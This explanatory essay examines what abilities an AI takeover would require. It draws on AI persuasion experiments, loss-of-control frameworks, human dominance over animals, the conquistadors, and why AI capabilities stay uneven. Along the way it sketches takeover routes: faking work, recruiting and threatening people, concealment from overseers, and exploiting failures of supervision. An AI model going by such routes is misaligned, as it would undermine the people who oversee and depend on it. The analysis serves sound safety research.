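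Sometimes people will give an AI access that it couldn't gain on its own. Redwood Research expects companies to give more capable AI systems more freedom and access, because that will make them more productive. An AI that is bad at breaking into a company's systems may not need to if the company has already given it the passwords.

AI systems could also persuade people to do things the systems can't do themselves, such as signing a lease, repairing a machine or working in a laboratory. Persuasion could make up for many weaknesses, so how persuasive AI systems are matters a lot.

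### How well AI systems persuade people

The most thorough comparison with skilled humans is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. Participants then rated the position again, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

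| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which topics to use, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The researchers later gave 43 of them another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose by one point, possibly by chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

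The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of roughly human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

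This is an example of one strength making up for another. The AI didn't need a deeper understanding of the person it was talking to, because it could supply far more arguments. Earlier research points in a similar direction, though not unanimously. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a large 2025 experiment found that factual richness mattered much more than personalisation, while a 2024 study found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

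The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. People gave an average of 21.3p more than the control group after talking to the AI, and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

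An AI recruiting accomplices would have to persuade people to do much more than change an opinion or give a few pence to charity. The participants had also signed up for a paid study and were talking to strangers by text. Hackenburg and colleagues note that friends, experienced negotiators or people speaking face to face might do better against AI. The AI would also have to reach its targets. However, it might need only a few helpers. If one person in 100,000 agreed, ten million conversations would produce 100 helpers. But many of the people who didn't agree could report it, so recruiting on that scale would be hard to keep secret.

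### Why nobody has measured the requirements

Policy researchers mostly write about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down AI systems. This is broader than takeover. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control while they still keep it at more important levels.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three broad abilities that AI systems would need to cause an active loss of control: concealing their behaviour from overseers, planning and acting autonomously in complex environments, and evading attempts to regain control. It adds that experts disagree on the exact combination or level needed. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on testing AI models for power-seeking, gives a different list, drawn from earlier research: agency, deception, situational awareness (roughly,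 an AI's knowledge of its own circumstances), the ability to copy itself and adapt without help, and AI research. The system must also have a tendency to use these abilities to gain control.

Karnofsky expects AI systems to mix methods, so they may not need every ability on such lists. They might fake their work long enough to recruit a few people, use those people to threaten others in powerful positions, and gain military resources that way. If he is right, hacking, money, persuasion and threats are partly interchangeable, and a weakness in any one of them offers little protection.

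Probably only some of the abilities useful for a takeover can replace one another. Hacking and earning money look fairly interchangeable, since either can pay for servers and staff. Long-term planning looks much harder to replace. If the AI left the planning to a human accomplice, that person would be running the operation, and it might no longer be an AI takeover. Concealment is also hard to delegate, because each new helper could give the plan away.

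Nobody has tested which abilities an AI system would need to take over. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no clear consensus on which abilities are necessary, what smaller skills make them up, or how strong each would have to be. Several companies have set thresholds for abilities such as AI research, but they base them on various proxy measures rather than on loss of control. Researchers can test hacking or deception separately in a laboratory, but they can't safely stage a realistic takeover attempt against a whole society. This makes it much harder to find out whether great skill at one would make up for weakness at the other.

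The requirements also change as people's defences do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this as a gap:

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

Here *C*_AI is the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time *t*, and *C*_control is society's combined ability to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt them. The equation is only schematic, since neither quantity has an agreed measure. But it implies that an AI could come closer to a takeover without improving if people became worse at controlling it, and that better defences could put a takeover out of reach again.

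Because of this uncertainty, developers might be reassured by low scores on an ability they think is essential when the AI has another way to get the same result. A weakness that nobody measures might also be what is preventing a takeover, and then nobody would notice when it disappeared.

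## How humans came to dominate with uneven abilities

Nobody can safely test what an AI takeover would require, but there is one well-known case of a newcomer gaining power over rivals that beat it in many ways. Humans now decide whether lions, elephants and whales survive. One argument uses this case to show that AI wouldn't have to close all its capability gaps before it could take over:

1. Humans dominate other species.
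2. Human abilities are uneven, and some are worse than those of other animals.
3. So a species can dominate others without being good at everything.
4. So AI systems could take over without being good at everything.

Humans clearly dominate other animals, though rats and mosquitoes thrive despite our efforts to control them. Clarke and Heyes (2016) point out in *The swashbuckling anthropologist* that people out-competed many other animals despite being weak and slow and having dull senses.

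Humans can make up for those physical weaknesses with tools, though. A person who can't outrun a wolf can still plan a trap. The gaps that might hold an AI back are mostly mental, so the argument is much stronger if humans also have mental weaknesses compared with other animals.

### Chimpanzees and number memory

The most famous evidence of a human mental weakness comes from a Japanese experiment. Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007) describes teaching chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen, then testing their memory of where the numerals had been. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in scattered positions for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. The shortest of these times is too brief to look around the screen. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in the right order, which a random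 guesser would have a 1 in 120 chance of doing.

At 650 milliseconds, nine university students and a young chimpanzee called Ayumu all got roughly 80% correct. At 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed near 80%, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*. Ayumu's mother, the other chimpanzee in this comparison, did worse than the average student.

But the comparison wasn't fair. Ayumu did ten sessions of 50 trials and had practised similar tasks beforehand, whereas each student did a single session. He was also the best of the young chimpanzees, and the students weren't picked for their memory. In Silberberg and Kearns (2009), *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, two people practised the task and both became as accurate as Ayumu. According to Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, another pair of researchers later trained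 two students to beat him. Four people is a small sample, but it's enough to show that some people can match him with practice.

*On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) reviewed this and other experiments on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. It concluded that chimpanzees can hold about one to three items, the level of a child of four or five, while adult humans can hold five to nine. *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*, in The Conversation, describes another test, in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best performers remembered at least four items, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven, which would be within the human range.

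A better candidate is matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. Being unpredictable helps against a clever opponent. Collins (2016), in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success*, reports that chimpanzees can settle on the mathematically predicted pattern of play faster than people do. If this finding holds up, chimpanzees have a real but narrow advantage.

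### Apes and two-year-olds

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) used a broader test to compare 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each participant spent three to five hours in total on the same 16 kinds of task. Ten concerned the physical world, such as space, quantities and causes. The other six were social and involved learning from others, communicating and working out what someone intends. The table shows the percentage of correct answers overall and on four of the tasks.

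| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Keeping track of a reward that changes place | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at physical tasks and far better at most social ones. This is evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, since then the children should have been ahead by about the same amount on both.

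The children's abilities were also very uneven, and chimpanzees beat them by a wide margin at using a stick. But each participant had only one try with the stick, and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. Adult humans are much better with sticks than two-year-olds, so the result is better evidence about people's early abilities than about their adult ones.

The tests may also be too crude to detect some differences. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, and the results were largely comparable to those of apes. Another team reported a similar result in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. If monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees all score about the same, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weaker evidence that their abilities are equal.

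Herrmann and colleagues themselves raise another possibility, that what sets humans apart may be a general ability to reason about things they can't see, including other people's thoughts. The children did better than the apes on some physical tasks that involved hidden causes, such as working out from a rattling noise which container held the reward (85% against 61% for chimpanzees).

There is little evidence that adult humans are mentally worse than other animals at anything important. There is better evidence that people start out roughly level with apes on many physical problems and far ahead at learning from others.

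### People compared with other people

Humans are far better than chimpanzees at some things and barely better at others. Differences between individual people look much more even across abilities. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern the psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904. Read and colleagues cite research linking working memory to reading, arithmetic and reasoning about unfamiliar problems. In one study, working memory at age five predicted school results six years later better than IQ did.

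Suppose scores on two tests follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. People who score two standard deviations above average on one test will average one standard deviation above the mean on the other. Only about 12% of them will score below average on the second test, compared with half if the scores were unrelated.

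The correlation between people's scores on different tests means that few people resemble today's AI systems, which can prove new theorems yet get questions wrong that a child could answer. It doesn't show that humans are good at everything, because the tests compare people with other people. If everybody were terrible at remembering flashed numerals, their scores on that test could still correlate strongly with their arithmetic scores.

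People with savant syndrome come closer, since they combine an extraordinary ability with severe mental disabilities. Live Science's *Chimps Have Better Short-term Memory Than Humans* reports Matsuzawa's claim that the few people with a memory like Ayumu's are typically savants. But the students who matched Ayumu after some practice suggest that he was wrong about that skill. The argument from human dominance would be more convincing if a group of savants had outmanoeuvred a group of ordinary people. History has no clear example of this, but savants are so rare that its absence proves little.

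### Learning from other people

If people aren't born much better than apes at handling the physical world, something else must explain their success. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Henrich (2016) argues that the explanation is culture, the tools and know-how that people copy from one another and improve over generations. His favourite evidence is how clever people fare without the right culture.

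In 1860, Robert Burke and William Wills led an expedition across Australia and were later stranded at Cooper's Creek. They couldn't fish or hunt effectively, and survived for a while on fish from local Aboriginal people and bread made from nardoo, an aquatic fern. Nardoo is toxic unless properly prepared, and it depleted the explorers' vitamin B1. The local people ground, leached and heated it, and ate it with mussel shells. Any local teenager could have done these things, and Henrich argues that the explorers' intelligence didn't save them.

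Individual intelligence can even be harmful. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by soaking and toasting it for a long time. A sensible cook might skip some steps because the root would still taste fine, but eating amounts of cyanide too small to taste causes serious harm over the years. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* uses this example of Henrich's to argue that a population whose members have fairly weak intelligence can develop better solutions over generations than any genius could alone.

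If culture depends on people copying each other, a smaller population should be worse at keeping it. Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia thousands of years ago, leaving about 4,000 people. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool and had lost bone tools and fishing gear. People just across the strait had almost all the same tools and hundreds more. But this is a single case, and changes in climate or diet might explain some of the losses.

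Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna tested the idea in two laboratory experiments of 100 people each. Participants had to copy a picture using complicated image-editing software, then write advice for the next "generation". Some learned from one person in the previous generation and others from five. After ten generations of beginners, everyone who had learned from five people was more skilled than everyone who had learned from one. When the first generation consisted of experts instead, skill declined more slowly in the groups with five teachers and settled at a higher level. However, editing pictures is very different from maintaining a society's technology.

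Clarke and Heyes agree that culture explains much of our success but say Henrich never makes clear what is special about human learning. Young rats, for example, also seek out adults and eat what they eat. Collins doubts Henrich's suggestion that people don't have much more raw brainpower than chimpanzees. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) lists several rival explanations for how humans evolved, including hunting smaller prey as large animals declined, and the need to deceive and manipulate others within a group.

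If Henrich is even partly right, humans came to dominate because one great strength, learning from others, helped them overcome many of their weaknesses. Bostrom suggests that an AI could similarly use skill at AI research to gain the other abilities it needs.

AI systems begin with a large part of human culture because they train on what people have written. They seem much worse at adding to it from their own experience. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues. If that weakness persists, AI systems will lack part of what made humans powerful. Notes could partly make up for this, and copies of an AI could share them far faster than people can.

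### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Culture took a very long time to make humans dominant, but an AI takeover might have to happen quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, used faster conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue that a conqueror need not start with more power than everyone else combined.

| Conqueror | Force | Target | What helped, besides weapons and tactics |
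|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, from 1519 | About 500 men and 13 horses at the start | The Aztec empire of several million people | Local allies, a captured emperor and, later, smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers at the start | The Inca empire, which was larger | A civil war, a plague and a captured emperor |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, from 1506 | Usually about 1,000 European soldiers | Important ports around the Indian Ocean | Local allies, better ships and some support from Portugal |

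Kokotajlo began with Cortés and Pizarro and predicted he would find a third case from around the same time. He then looked and found Afonso, whom he hadn't heard of before.

Kokotajlo doesn't think technology alone explains these victories. Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did in several battles. Kokotajlo also doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century, and Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI with slightly better technology and slightly more cunning than its opponents might be able to take over too.

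Kokotajlo acknowledges that he is not a historian. The best-known objection to his argument is that Old World diseases devastated the Americas before or during the conquests. He replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage, that it killed Cortés's allies as well, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He read several histories after writing the post, and he says in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hasn't changed. His reply works better for Mexico than for Peru, where plague and civil war had already weakened the Incas when Pizarro arrived.

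Another objection is that a small force didn't conquer Mexico on its own. By the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so roughly 1% of his army was Spanish. The conquest was partly a war between Mexican peoples, which the Spanish exploited. This fits Kokotajlo's point about diplomacy, but it means the conquerors needed an existing conflict and many willing helpers. The Spanish also took decades to gain full control of Peru.

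What we know about the conquerors' cunning comes largely from their own accounts. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that the Spanish accounts present the conquest as a just war and belittle the local people. Writers with that aim had good reason to exaggerate their own skill.

The successes also stand out more than the failures. Afonso failed to capture Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led a Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them made it to Mexico.

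These cases show that a group with few resources can sometimes win quickly, but they're much weaker evidence about whether a group with uneven abilities can. The conquerors knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves, but they were ordinary adults who could plan, lie, bargain and remember what happened the week before. If Kokotajlo is right that strategy and diplomacy were decisive, the conquests are a reason to doubt that an AI which regularly misjudged people could succeed.

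### Does the human case apply to AI?

Perhaps people only needed to be good enough at each important ability, and they were. The toddlers who did worse than chimpanzees at tracking a moving reward still got 57% right. By contrast, an AI that can't remember its plan for more than a day might not be able to carry out a takeover, however brilliant it is at hacking.

A defender of the argument can reply that individual people weren't good enough either. Burke and Wills, for example, couldn't feed themselves. Groups of people were good enough because they had tools and inherited knowledge, so it would be fairer to look at a group of AI systems with software, shared notes and human helpers. That's a reasonable reply, but it implies that something in the group has to make up for each serious weakness.

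People are good at making up for each other's weaknesses because their abilities differ. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that hunter-gatherers' wide social networks allowed people to specialise in different tasks. Suppose a group needs ten rare skills, and each person independently has a 5% chance of having each one. A band of 30 people has about a 9% chance of having all ten skills, while a network of 150 has a better than 99% chance.

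Copies of one AI model share the same gaps, so they don't get this benefit and would need help from different AI models or from people. The Spanish in Mexico got similar help by recruiting local allies, but they could recruit openly, unlike an AI trying to hide its plans.

Humans also had a long time to learn from their mistakes. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* traces how people passed on skills over the last 3.3 million years and argues that trial and error works best when a society guides it, as in an apprenticeship. If one band ate a poisonous plant, others could learn to avoid it. AI systems might get only a few attempts at a takeover, since each failure would warn people.

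On the other hand, AI systems could learn from the written record of human conflicts without repeating them, and they could practise hacking or persuasion much faster than people. The conquistadors won quickly partly because their societies had already learned from earlier conflicts. Practising a whole takeover would be harder, because an AI would need to know how people would respond, and a simulation could get that wrong.

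The biggest difference between early humans and AI systems is probably supervision. AI companies can test their models for dangerous abilities, retrain them if the results are bad and switch them off, while no other species had that control over early humans. Opposition also matters when humans try to conquer each other. One reader of Kokotajlo's post asked why there aren't more takeovers today, and suggested that powerful countries might punish anyone who attempted one.

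Supervision doesn't always work, though. Cortés invaded Mexico against his superiors' orders. When they sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztec emperor was wary of Cortés but still let him into the capital, and the Inca emperor let Pizarro approach because he claimed to come in peace. In each case, people who could probably have stopped a small group misjudged it until it was too late. But the Aztecs and Incas had never met such invaders, whereas people have worried about AI takeover for decades and can prepare for it.

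A modest version of the argument holds. People took over much of the world with very uneven abilities and without being stronger or faster than their rivals, so AI's failures at some things that are easy for us don't show that it is harmless. But the human example doesn't show that AI could take over while it was bad at long-term planning, concealment or understanding people. Humans planned far better than any animal they competed with, and they didn't need to plan very well to outwit a mammoth, whereas an AI would have to outwit people.

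## Why AI abilities are uneven and why gaps may last

An AI that planned badly or misjudged people would probably fail at a takeover, so it matters whether such weaknesses will last. People who expect them to last point to how developers train models and to kinds of work that are hard to train for this way.

### What training leaves out

Bhatia's experiment with the 15 puzzle shows the simplest way for a gap to form. He trained a small model on a million solutions to randomly scrambled puzzles, and it then solved 99.9% of new ones. But it failed when a puzzle was one move from solved, and when a puzzle was already solved and it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

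This happens because random scrambling almost never produces an easy puzzle. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training puzzles probably included none. Human writing may have similar gaps, because people rarely explain what everyone already knows.

Adding easy puzzles to the training data would probably fix Bhatia's model. But someone has to notice the gap first, and that is much harder with a model that does thousands of different things.

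Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a more general theory, in which training is a limited budget that abilities compete for. Each training step moves the model's adjustable numbers a short way in the direction −*g*, which reduces its error fastest. An ability *Cᵢ* then improves by roughly

Δ*Cᵢ* ≈ *η* ⟨∇*Cᵢ*, −*g*⟩

where *η* sets the size of the step and the angle brackets measure how well the step lines up with the direction that would improve that ability. Dividing each ability's alignment by the total for all abilities gives its share of the step. Adding up these shares over the whole of training, weighted by the length of each step, gives every ability a total *Wᵢ*, and

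Σ *Wᵢ* = *B*

where *B* is the combined length of all the steps. If *B* is fixed, a larger total for one ability means less for the others.

Training does little to improve abilities that its objective barely rewards. Suppose long-range, consistent behaviour gets only 2% of the weight that short-range prediction gets, and training on prediction contributes another 1% as a side effect. Long-range consistency would then improve at about 3% of the speed it could reach if training aimed at it directly.

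Shu and Wei ran no experiments, and one of their main theorems seems too strong. According to the theorem, an uneven split of the training budget must lead to uneven gains, apart from small errors. But an ability that gets two units of training and gains one point from each improves as much as an ability that gets one unit and gains two points from it. The theorem holds only if a unit of training produces about the same improvement in every ability, which seems unlikely.

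The theory also shows how gaps could close. A neglected ability can improve through transfer from other training, through added training aimed at it, or through a larger overall budget. If the weakest ability gets 2% of the budget, a budget ten times larger gives it ten times as much training at the same share. As with Gans's bridge, the ability could become good enough without the profile becoming more even.

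### Tracing the failures of a small network

It's hard to find out why a large model fails at something, because nobody knows exactly which intermediate steps it should be taking. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoids this problem by inventing a game whose steps are all known.

Each board in the game puts four weights into five slots. Only the total in the first slot matters. A total of 12 or less makes the board "low", 24 or more makes it "high", and anything in between makes it "neutral". A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone. The switch sets the odds for the next board:

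| Switch | Next board low | Next board neutral | Next board high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| On | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A small neural network sees a sequence of boards and has to give the odds for the next one. To do this well, it has to add up the first slot and keep track of the switch.

Tsiokos trained three networks whose average error on ordinary games was less than a thirtieth of the pass mark. But all three failed on sequences designed to test their memory, such as a high board followed by several neutral ones. Their worst errors were about 25 percentage points, as large as if they had gotten the switch backwards. A predictor that ignored every earlier board was off by at most 19 points.

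Another three networks misread the category of some boards. Of their 473 misreadings, 433 involved boards whose first-slot total was within one of a cut-off, though only 930 of the 24,435 boards Tsiokos tested each network on are that close.

To test what the networks had learned about addition, Tsiokos also trained a simple classifier to read the slot totals from their internal state. It read the first slot correctly on 97–98% of boards but the other four on only 5–10%, worse than before the networks were trained. When Tsiokos changed the game so that any slot could matter, the classifier could read all five on 88–95% of boards. The networks seem to have learned the parts of the arithmetic that the game rewarded.

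He then tried several fixes. Feeding a network's own slot totals directly into its prediction cut the number of misread boards in three runs from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39. Supplying exact totals, with a separate input for each possible total, cut it to 0, 0 and 2. When the network received the exact totals as plain numbers instead, it misread 317, 121 and 10 boards. Some networks failed other parts of the test even with exact totals.

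These networks have about 40,000 adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a large language model. Tsiokos used one family of games and three runs per condition, and he couldn't explain 19 of the 42 failures he looked at most closely. So his results are weak evidence about Claude or GPT, but they do show that a good average can hide serious failures and that a network can compute something without using it properly.

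Someone who expects gaps to close could point out that the exact totals removed nearly all the misreadings. Like giving a language model a calculator, this can remove a weakness from the whole system even if the network inside never loses it.

### Work that is hard to check or to write down

Toner suggests four reasons why AI might stay better at some kinds of work than others. One is that some results are much easier to check. A computer can check a proof or a program, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy was any good. Another of her examples is planning a child's summer holidays, which involves comparing camps, reading reviews and finding out where the child's friends are going. This isn't intellectually demanding, but the result is hard to score.

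Experimental History's *Infinite midwit* goes further and argues that judgement about vague questions, such as how to live a good life, can't be trained at all. In its view, AI has had this gap since 2022 and the gap shows no sign of shrinking.

That seems too strong, because developers can train on human ratings, and experts can write down what good work looks like. Google DeepMind and the evaluation company Artificial Analysis did this for a test of 200 professional tasks, according to Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026). People from 83 professions helped design the tasks, each of which would take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. In one, the AI has to find doors and windows that don't match in the plans, cross-sections and elevations of a five-storey building. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, came first, meeting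 56.6% of the harder criteria, but its lead over the next two models was too small to be conclusive.

Developers could use criteria like these as a training signal, but a model might learn to meet them without doing good work. That risk is probably greatest where experts find quality hardest to describe.

Toner's next reason is that a model can only use what is in its input. A programmer can paste code straight into that input. But one of Toner's colleagues at Georgetown spends nearly all her time managing their research centre's finances. She has to use several clumsy university websites, know which guidance is out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception and stay on good terms with them so that they'll help. Toner suspects that an AI system built for this job would work only at Georgetown.

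This gap could shrink as employers give agents access to their email, documents and internal websites. Employers also have reason to write down more of what their staff know. An AI could pick up the rest by asking, as a new employee does, but it would have to remember the answers.

### Opponents and the Go programs

Toner also distinguishes between settings where everyone wants the AI to succeed and settings where someone wants it to fail. A scientist who uses AI for research has no reason to trick it, but an AI that reads web pages or customers' messages may come across hidden instructions written to mislead it, and in a war the enemy would try hard to make it fail. Toner grants that models are getting somewhat harder to trick. This reason for unevenness is the most relevant to takeover, because people would be trying to make the AI fail.

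The best example of a superhuman system with a lasting weakness comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and other researchers trained another program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from the games. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker.

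The attacker's main trick was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The trick also worked against other strong Go programs without further training of the attacker. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned it and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

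In 2024, members of the same group tested three ways to repair the weakness and trained a new attacker against each repaired program.

| Repair | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the original attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| Using a different kind of neural network | 78% |

Some of the repairs protected against the old attack, but most of the successful new attackers found another version of the ring trick. This is strong evidence that a system can be far better than people at a task and still have a weakness that people can exploit, even after its developers know about it. Go should also be an easy case, because the rules are simple, a computer can tell who won, and the programs train by playing against an opponent.

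The case has limits, though, because the researchers could play as many games as they liked against a program that never changed. People might have the same advantage over an AI whose developers still held a copy, but they'd have less chance to probe one that had escaped and was learning from each encounter. Pelrine also needed a computer to find the trick, and nearly everyone else who played KataGo lost.

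A Go program also can't check whether it has seen this trick before. A person who fell for it once would look out for it the next time, and an AI that could reason in words and remember its defeats might do the same. The 2024 tests covered particular versions of specialised programs, so they don't show that later versions or general-purpose models have the same weakness.

### Physical work and Moravec's paradox

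Toner's last reason is that some work is physical. Her husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, finds out why they don't quite work, and builds new ones. A senior colleague could advise him by video, but would be drawing on decades of hands-on experience that an AI doesn't have. Automated laboratories already exist for simpler work, such as mixing powders and liquids and measuring the result.

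In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is very recent. Seeing seems easy to us because our brains do an enormous amount of unconscious processing, and reasoning seems hard because we aren't very good at it.

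The paradox is a bigger problem for systems that learn mainly from text, since people can't write down how they do things unconsciously. Recent tests of vision suggest that some of the gap remains:

| Test | Best earlier score | Best later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading analogue clocks | 13.3% (September 2025) | 66.7% (September 2026) | 89.1% |
| Spotting mistakes in half-built IKEA furniture | 28% (November 2025) | 80% (September 2026) | No figure |
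| Judging everyday scenes | No figure | 53.6% (October 2026) | 93.1% |
| Answering questions about scientific images | No figure | 64% (November 2026) | No figure |

The clock scores come from ClockBench, a set of 180 clock faces. In 2025, extra reasoning did little to help models read them, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The best model was right 50.1% of the time in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and 66.7% of the time a few months later in Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026). The human score comes from only five people.

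Reading a clock is difficult partly because a model has to find the hands, tell them apart, estimate two angles and combine them. The training data also adds to the difficulty because, according to Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026), online photos of clocks tend to show the same few times, such as ten past ten. A model may therefore memorise those pictures without learning the rule for telling the time. This is the same sort of gap as the missing easy puzzles in Bhatia's experiment.

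The test of everyday scenes is better evidence that some gaps will last. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) describes 522 questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or who in a room has unspoken authority. Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian examined over 8,500 wrong answers. They attributed 94% to the models missing something in the picture and 5% to bad reasoning. Letting the models reason for longer didn't help, and sometimes made their results worse.

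The pattern is similar for scientific images. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one point higher, 60% to 59%. Looking again doesn't seem to help much if a model can't see the important detail.

Some of these weaknesses could matter in a takeover. An AI that can't tell who has authority in a room would be worse at manipulating the people there, although it could avoid the problem by dealing with them in writing.

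But the speed of improvement is a good reason to doubt that Moravec's paradox will protect people for long. The furniture scores, from IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺* (2026), rose 52 percentage points in ten months, nearly tripling. That is a large gain, even though the test uses only 60 photos of three pieces of furniture and the models get the official instructions.

Robots are improving too. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 beat most specialised robot-control systems on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. Anthropic also says the model got better at controlling real robots on tasks it had never trained for. Anthropic sells the model, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. Still, if the claims are accurate, a general model can gain physical skills without practising each one.

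### Memory and learning on the job

People usually get better at a new job with practice, but today's language models mostly don't. Their parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, normally stay fixed afterward. The models can use whatever is in their input, but they don't build up skills from one job to the next.

Developers could in principle keep training a model on its own experience, but new training can damage old abilities. In one experiment, Tsiokos started with networks that could correctly add up all 1,555 possible short sequences of weights, then trained them to predict the next board. After one training step, three copies got only 393, 5 and 518 sequences right.

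The damage was partly avoidable. With steps a tenth as large, the copies still got 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553 right, although accuracy fell further as the changes added up. When Tsiokos kept the new training from changing the adding part, that part still worked perfectly. But freezing all of a network's existing skills this way would also prevent new experience from improving them.

Weak memory still seems to affect the best models. Mowshowitz relays a report from Andon Labs, which tests AIs by having them manage a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Fable 5.2 did poorly. It negotiated badly, paid 40% more for its stock and struggled with memory. It also suspected that suppliers' failures and customers' complaints were traps, and it placed small, cautious orders, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of weak memory.

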